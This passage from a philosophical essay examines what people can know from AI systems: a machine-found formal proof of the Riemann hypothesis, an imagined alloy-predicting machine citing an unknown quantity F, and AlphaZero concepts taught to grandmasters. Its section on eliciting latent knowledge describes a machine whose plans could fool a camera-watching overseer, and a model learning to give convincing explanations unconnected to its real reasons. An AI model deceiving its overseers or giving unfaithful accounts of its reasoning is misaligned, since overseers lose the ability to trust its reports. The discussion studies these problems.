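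Claude is much more like Simon than Appel and Haken's computer was, because it found the proof as well as working through cases. But nobody has to take Claude's word for the Riemann proof, because Alpöge published every step in a form that other people's programs could check. It is as if Simon had given the Martians his notes and they had a reliable way to check them. Tymoczko would still be right that the Martians' confidence was partly empirical.

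Burge disagreed about that last point. In 1998 he extended his account of testimony to computers, and argued that someone who accepts a theorem from a computer can know it a priori, even though she has to see the screen to read it. He later gave up the corresponding claim about human testimony, and his reasons seem to apply to computers too. He and Tymoczko were arguing about what kind of knowledge people get from a computer proof, and neither argument gives the number theorist a reason to doubt that she has knowledge.

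In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig examined how much experts depend on one another. He described a physics paper with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for all of it. Hardwig argued that either each author knew the result without having most of the evidence, or only the group knew it. The number theorist and the engineer are in a similar position, since each has what the other lacks.

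But Hardwig's second option helps less with the Riemann hypothesis. Between them, the physicists understood all the evidence, so it made some sense to say that the group had the evidence. No group has divided up the proof's 17 million lines so that each member could follow a share. If a group knows that the hypothesis is true, it knows this even though its members haven't followed the proof between them, and it is hard to see why a single person couldn't know it in the same way.

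### De Toffoli and Duede

De Toffoli and Duede take a harder line in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They say that mathematicians value proofs because proofs provide reasons that don't depend on testimony. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle anyone can check a proof for herself. They think a proof can properly justify a mathematical belief only if people can understand it and share it with each other. Nobody can do this with the Lean code, so on their view it isn't a proof in the sense that matters.

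If this means that nobody is justified in believing the Riemann hypothesis, and so that nobody knows it, the conclusion doesn't follow from a lack of non-testimonial reasons. De Toffoli and Duede themselves grant that mathematicians use results from outside their own fields on trust, and presumably a topologist who uses a theorem about primes in this way can know that the theorem is true.

They could reply that the topologist is at the end of a chain that begins with someone who understood a proof, whereas the chain for the Riemann hypothesis begins with someone watching a program run. That difference is real, and unusual in mathematics, but plenty of knowledge begins with somebody reading an instrument. A nurse who tells a patient that his temperature is 39 degrees has only read a thermometer, and he can still learn from her that he has a fever. What matters is whether the instrument is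 reliable, and the Riemann proof has been tested far more thoroughly than most thermometers.

Given enough time, people could also check the code for themselves. At an optimistic ten seconds per line of Lean, for eight hours a day, one person would need about sixteen years to check the original proof but less than a month to check the 76,000-line version. (She would still be trusting Mathlib, which is also very long.) After that month, she would have gone through the argument without relying on a machine's verdict, but she might have no idea why the hypothesis was true, like Burnyeat's schoolboy, who accepts each step of a proof without seeing how the steps fit together. De Toffoli and Duede treat independence from other people's word and insight into the mathematics as parts of one ideal, but she could have the independence without the insight.

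So their argument is much more convincing if it means only that the Lean code isn't what mathematicians wanted. They say that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof. On this reading, they can agree that the number theorist knows the hypothesis is true, but add that she doesn't know it in the way she hoped to and doesn't understand why it is true.

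### What mathematicians wanted

Many mathematicians had said this long before. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Thurston thought that people knew the four-colour theorem was true, and that the controversy arose because they also wanted to understand it. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

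Weatherall and Wolfson go further and say that a proof no human can understand doesn't contribute to what mathematicians are doing. This seems too strong, given how many theorems depended on the Riemann hypothesis. They do accept that just knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. Their better point comes from Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent their best concepts and methods while looking for proofs. Alpöge's code is more useful than this oracle, since whatever ideas make the proof work are somewhere in it. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

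Three months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao warned in his essay that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the textbooks. Until recently, anyone who did well at the first stage usually helped with the rest, so it was reasonable to reward people mainly for solving problems. AI has made the first two stages much faster, and Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can explain them.

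Tao's rule of thumb is that a result shouldn't be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he says that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete". By that standard, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Masullo's draft are both incomplete, but for different reasons. Masullo's draft has gaps in its reasoning, so nobody can learn from it that the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof has no such gaps, but nobody can explain it yet. Tao's rule is sensible for journals, but it would have been strange to keep the answer secret until someone could explain the proof.

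Tao doesn't think a fluent write-up would be enough, either. When people write out their own proofs, they tend to slow down at the parts they found hard, adding an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to pay attention. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas only briefly. A polished version might make every step look equally easy, and readers could think they had understood more than they had.

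Tao also thinks that AI is likely to separate problem-solving from the goals it used to serve, such as understanding. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it, and points out that the AI industry has a financial incentive to pursue results that are easy to quote and benchmark. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a similar problem in how companies train their models. The reward that matters most is the proof checker's verdict, and a readable proof gets no more reward than an unreadable one.

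The number theorist has waited twenty years to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and she can use the result in her next paper. But she understands little more than she did before about *why* the number of primes stays so close to its expected value.

By 22 November, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide that tries to present the proof in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen claims that a number theorist can read and think about. The draft doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so for now readers have to rely on Lean to know whether they are true.

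## Answers from a machine in concepts no human has

Number theorists can't follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they understand what it proves. A machine could also give an answer that nobody understands because the answer uses a concept no human has.

Suppose an engineer is choosing an alloy for bolts deep inside a dam, where nobody can inspect or replace them. She describes one candidate to a machine that has learned from the service records of many thousands of metals, and it prints, "This alloy will crack because its F is high." F is a quantity the machine computes from an alloy's recipe. Metallurgists have compared F with hardness, grain size and everything else they measure, and it matches none of them. The machine's makers tested it on old alloys whose records they had withheld from it, and it correctly predicted whether they would crack 98 times out of 100. But these bolts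 would take thirty years to crack, and no quicker test exists.

The engineer understands "This alloy will crack" as well as anyone does, and that sentence alone is enough to make her choose a different alloy. "Its F is high" is more like the hiker's sentence about glorps, except that the botanist knew what a glorp was. No person knows what F is, and it isn't clear that the machine does.

### Whether a machine can have a concept of its own

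Recanati held that people can borrow a word from one another only if someone at the end of the chain uses it without deferring to anyone else. For F, the machine seems to be the only candidate.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys arguments that a language model's words refer to things because the model learned them from people who were writing about those things. Emma Borg, for example, thinks the words have their ordinary meanings through deference to the human community. On that view, a model that prints "arthritis" is in much the same position as the woman who had just heard the word from her doctor, and the chain of deference still ends with doctors.

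This doesn't help with F, because no human has ever written about it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They point out that models seem able to introduce new names, for instance for parts of a picture they have made out of keyboard characters. They suggest that a model has the intentions it needs for this if crediting it with beliefs and intentions best explains its behaviour. Jessica Pepp thinks a more basic capacity to have a thing in mind might be enough. But nobody can point to F as they could to part of a picture, so we would want some evidence that the machine is keeping track of anything when it uses the name.

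Researchers can look for such evidence inside a machine. According to Millière and Buckner, most theories hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it and the system uses that information. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a good example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

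They could do part of this with F. If they found the pattern that goes with a high F, they could strengthen that pattern and see whether the machine began to predict cracks in sound steel. But they couldn't check that the pattern carries information about F, because the machine's own reading is the only sign that an alloy has a high F. With the bridge, they knew independently which texts were about it.

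The machine must also be able to get F wrong. Millière and Buckner give the standard example of a state in a frog's brain that occurs in response to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for flies-or-bees and is never wrong. Similarly, if "high F" just means that the machine gives a high reading, the machine can't be wrong about F, and we learn nothing more about the alloy from the reading.

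Many philosophers deal with the frog case by asking what the frog's state is *for*. Evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, and training kept the machine's measure because it helped predict cracks. On this view, a high reading caused by a misplaced decimal point in the recipe would be an error. But this may not settle what F is. If two properties always occurred together in the training alloys, and either would have predicted the cracks, nothing in the machine's history makes F one rather than the other.

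The machine's excellent record doesn't settle the question either. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other calculates it from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. People who think understanding consists in good performance would say the first program understands falling better, while those who think it depends on what is inside the program would choose the second. Chen and colleagues don't take sides. But however well "high F" predicts, it is hardly a concept if it is only a label for "resembles one of these 412 alloys that cracked".

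Some machines seem to work in terms that people don't share. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a program that plays as well as a grandmaster. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which are responsible for its best play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. This makes it more believable that a machine could have some concept F that no human has, but it doesn't prove it, since the deeper layers might contain only useful patterns that aren't concepts.

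### What the engineer believes about F

Suppose that the machine has a concept of F and that F is a real property of metals. On Recanati's account, the engineer believes that the alloy has a lot of that property, whatever it is. If she writes this in the project file and metallurgists discover what F is in fifty years, they will be able to learn something definite from the file about the alloy she turned down. Until then, the belief is of little use to anyone. She can't say whether heating the bolts would lower their F, or whether F matters in other metal objects, such as her bicycle.

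If the machine has no such concept, deferring to it is like deferring to the guru who didn't know what "alpha-enlightened" meant. The engineer believes only that the machine has labeled this alloy "high F". She is still better off than the guru's followers, because the label is good evidence that a metal will crack, while the guru's word wasn't evidence of anything.

But the engineer may not need the machine to have a concept at all. People measured temperature with thermometers, which have no concepts, long before physicists could explain what temperature was. They used the thermometer to pick out hotter and cooler things for themselves, and did not borrow the meaning of "30 degrees" from it. The engineer can pick out high-F alloys in the same way, by putting them through the machine. She would then be the competent user with whom the chain ends, though her competence would be limited.

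Thermometers filled with different liquids roughly agreed with one another and with how hot things felt, which gave people good reason to think the instruments were all measuring something. The engineer would have a similar reason if another machine, trained on different alloys, produced a measure that ranked metals in the same order, or if F predicted both rust and cracks. If only one machine produces F, and F predicts only cracks, "F" could be just a name for the machine's readings.

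### Whether the source has to know

Some philosophers would deny that the engineer can know anything on the machine's word unless the machine knows it too. Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, calls this the Speaker Knowledge Requirement: a listener knows something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. The requirement is attractive partly because testimonial knowledge seems to be second-hand, so somebody must have had it before. Listeners also rarely check what they hear, so if the speaker doesn't know, it seems to be luck that the listener ends up with the truth.

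Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, is the best-known counterexample. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her although she rejects the theory, and this isn't luck, because she takes her lessons from good textbooks. But biologists already knew what she teaches, so the case leaves room for a weaker requirement, that someone earlier in the chain must have known it.

Yu is more impressed by cases where the speaker has a defeater that the listener lacks. Suppose a clinic sends a woman someone else's test results by mistake, and she reads that she is prone to hallucinate animals. Her eyesight is perfect. She sees a fox by the bins, can't help believing her eyes, and tells her neighbour. She doesn't know that there is a fox, because she has a strong reason to distrust what she sees. Her neighbour has never heard about the test results, and seems to learn about the fox in the ordinary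 way. Nobody earlier in the chain knew that there was a fox, so the case also counts against the weaker requirement. Yu concludes that a listener needs a good enough route to the truth, and that the speaker's knowledge is only one way to provide it.

Baggio reaches a similar conclusion about machines in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*. According to closure principles, people who know something also know what they competently infer from it. According to counter-closure principles, someone who knows a conclusion only because she inferred it from a premise must have known the premise. Likewise, if a listener knows something only from a speaker, the speaker must have known it.

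Baggio thinks that these principles are false, and uses an example of Ted Warfield's against the one about inference. A man looks at his watch, decides that it is exactly 2:58, and infers that he isn't late for his meeting at seven. It is really 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

Baggio challenges the principle about testimony with an imaginary medical program, HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no specialist can explain them. The program suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors accept the diagnosis, and the treatment helps him. Baggio argues that the case has the same structure as Stella's, so anyone who thinks her pupils gain knowledge should say the same about the doctors.

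That comparison is a little too convenient, because the doctors could run the test. A cautious doctor would have treated the program's suggestion as a very good guess until the result came back, then relied mainly on the result. Baggio's other example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is closer to the alloy. It predicted the shapes of proteins before anyone knew them, so its predictions did not come from someone who already had the answers. But biologists understand what a protein's shape is, and they can check a prediction by experiment.

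The engineer can't check anything, but she can still know that the alloy will crack. Given the machine's record, relying on it is a good way to reach the truth, whether or not the machine knows anything about metal. But this depends on how well the record covers the case. If the new alloy contains an element that hardly appears in the old records, she can infer very little about it from 98 successes out of 100.

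The claim that the engineer knows its F is high is much harder to defend. All of those successes were predictions about cracks, and nobody has ever checked a statement about F. She also cannot rely on experts to notice evidence that F is not high, because no expert would recognise such evidence.

### An instrument or a speaker

Whether the machine's success in predicting cracks is a reason to believe what it says about F depends on whether the engineer trusts it as a speaker or relies on it as an instrument. If a metallurgist had predicted cracks as successfully as the machine, and said that this alloy would crack because of the sulphur in it, most engineers would believe her about the sulphur. They know that she is honest and understands metals, and both of these carry over from one remark to the next. An instrument's reliability doesn't carry over in this way, so a thermometer that has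 always been right is no reason to trust a barometer mounted on the same board.

Most definitions of testimony would make the machine an instrument rather than a testifier. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that these definitions usually require an intention to communicate, and presumes that present machines have no intentions. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that making a claim is an action the speaker has to answer for, and that nobody can hold a machine to account in this way.

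Baggio answers that things can do their jobs well or badly without being responsible for it. A heart that pumps unreliably is a bad heart, though nobody blames it, and by the same standard a machine could testify badly. This is true, but it is also true of a thermometer, so it gives the engineer no reason to treat the machine as more than an instrument.

Bell proposes treating a machine *as if* it were a human testifier when that helps to answer a question, while remembering how it differs from one. This works well for the bolts, because the engineer can ask how much weight she would give to a human expert with the same record and give the machine about as much. It works badly for F, because she would believe a colleague's explanation partly because she took it as a sincere report of what the colleague thought. DuVall (2026) similarly concludes in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*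 that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but not credible testifiers of the ordinary kind.

Sincere people can also be right about what will happen and wrong about why. A farmer may be very good at predicting rain from the ache in his knee and have a false theory about what makes it ache, but he at least believes the theory he gives. The machine might print "because its F is high" when something else entirely led to its prediction.

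### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers in AI safety have worked on a related problem for years. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave it its usual name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they imagined a machine guarding a diamond in a vault. The machine predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose footage would look good to people. But the footage could also look good if somebody had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. If the machine predicts the footage correctly in such a case, it must have registered the swap or tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train it to answer truthfully when people asked whether the diamond was still there.

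People can grade the machine's answers only when they can tell for themselves what happened. In those cases, two very different machines would both score perfectly. One would translate what it has registered about the diamond into human terms, and the other would predict what a person who had watched the footage would say. Their answers differ only when the footage deceives people, which is when people most need the truth.

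Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that no training method that depends only on a machine's behaviour can guarantee that the machine is honest, even if every answer is marked correctly. The proof doesn't show that such training usually fails, and it doesn't cover methods that involve looking inside the machine. It also assumes that everything people might ask about already has a name.

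The machine in the vault can at least translate its answer into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it might record what is at every point in space, from which it could easily work out whether the diamond was in the vault. But F may have no human equivalent. This needn't matter for the bolts, because the engineer can reject the alloy without understanding F, just as people who learned that a plan involved tampering could reject it without understanding how the tampering worked.

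It does matter for the machine's explanation. The trainers could grade its predictions about cracks, but they could never grade a remark about F. If they rewarded explanations that metallurgists found convincing, the machine might well have learned to blame sulphur, regardless of what had led to its prediction. The mention of F is slightly reassuring, since no metallurgist would have found it convincing. But the machine could also have learned that people prefer explanations that contain a technical term, as they did with "dryholysis".

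If researchers suppressed the machine's internal pattern for F and the machine stopped predicting that the alloy would crack, they would have good evidence that F had led to the prediction. But they still wouldn't know whether a high F makes metals crack. A falling barometer leads a forecaster to predict a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm. To find out whether F is a cause, somebody would have to make similar alloys with a lower F and wait thirty years to see whether they crack.

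So the engineer may know that the alloy will crack and, with the researchers' help, that the machine based its prediction on F. She doesn't know that the alloy will crack *because* its F is high. Even if she did, she would understand very little. The machine's explanation is only a bit better than the one a medical candidate gives in a play by Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. It would be no better if "F" meant only "whatever makes metals crack", but F comes in amounts and applies to other metals. If the explanation is true, this alloy has something in common with others that have a high F, and a similar alloy with a lower F should last longer.

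### Teaching grandmasters

The engineer would probably learn more about F from examples than from further sentences about it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people AlphaZero's concepts in this way. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

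Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of the program that lacked them, which eliminated 97.6 per cent. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because these didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough.

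The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which one a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

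| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three, and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this only a proof of concept, since four people are a very small sample. They also admit that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied other surprising positions would have helped rule this out.

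In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost. A grandmaster who had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept solved two of four new ones after studying it.

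If someone had only told the grandmaster to move the bishop there "because its F is high", he could have played one good move but would have had no idea what to do in the next position. The actual grandmasters have no word for the concept, but they can sometimes find the right move without the machine, whereas the engineer has a word she can't apply without it. Dealing with similar cases in this way is one of the abilities on Hills's list for understanding why. The grandmasters may not be able to explain the concept in their own words. They commented intelligently on particular moves, but even Schut and colleagues thought their own description of what the puzzles on one concept had in common might not fully capture it.

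The grandmasters also didn't have to trust AlphaZero as much as the engineer has to trust her machine. They could play through its moves and see for themselves much of what made the moves good. This was more like Pépin's lesson in testing a steak than taking somebody's word.

Metallurgists could try the same thing with F by studying microscope photographs of alloys with high and low readings, then trying to sort new ones. But chess suits this method unusually well because the player can see the whole position, whereas F might depend on forty ingredients at once in a way that no photograph would show. Schut and colleagues also chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts, so a beginner would probably have got as little from the puzzles as Newton got from the angel.

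If the metallurgists did learn to recognise a high F, the chain of deference could end with them. The engineer might never learn to do it herself, but she would be borrowing the word from people, as Putnam did with "elm", and she could ask them what it meant.
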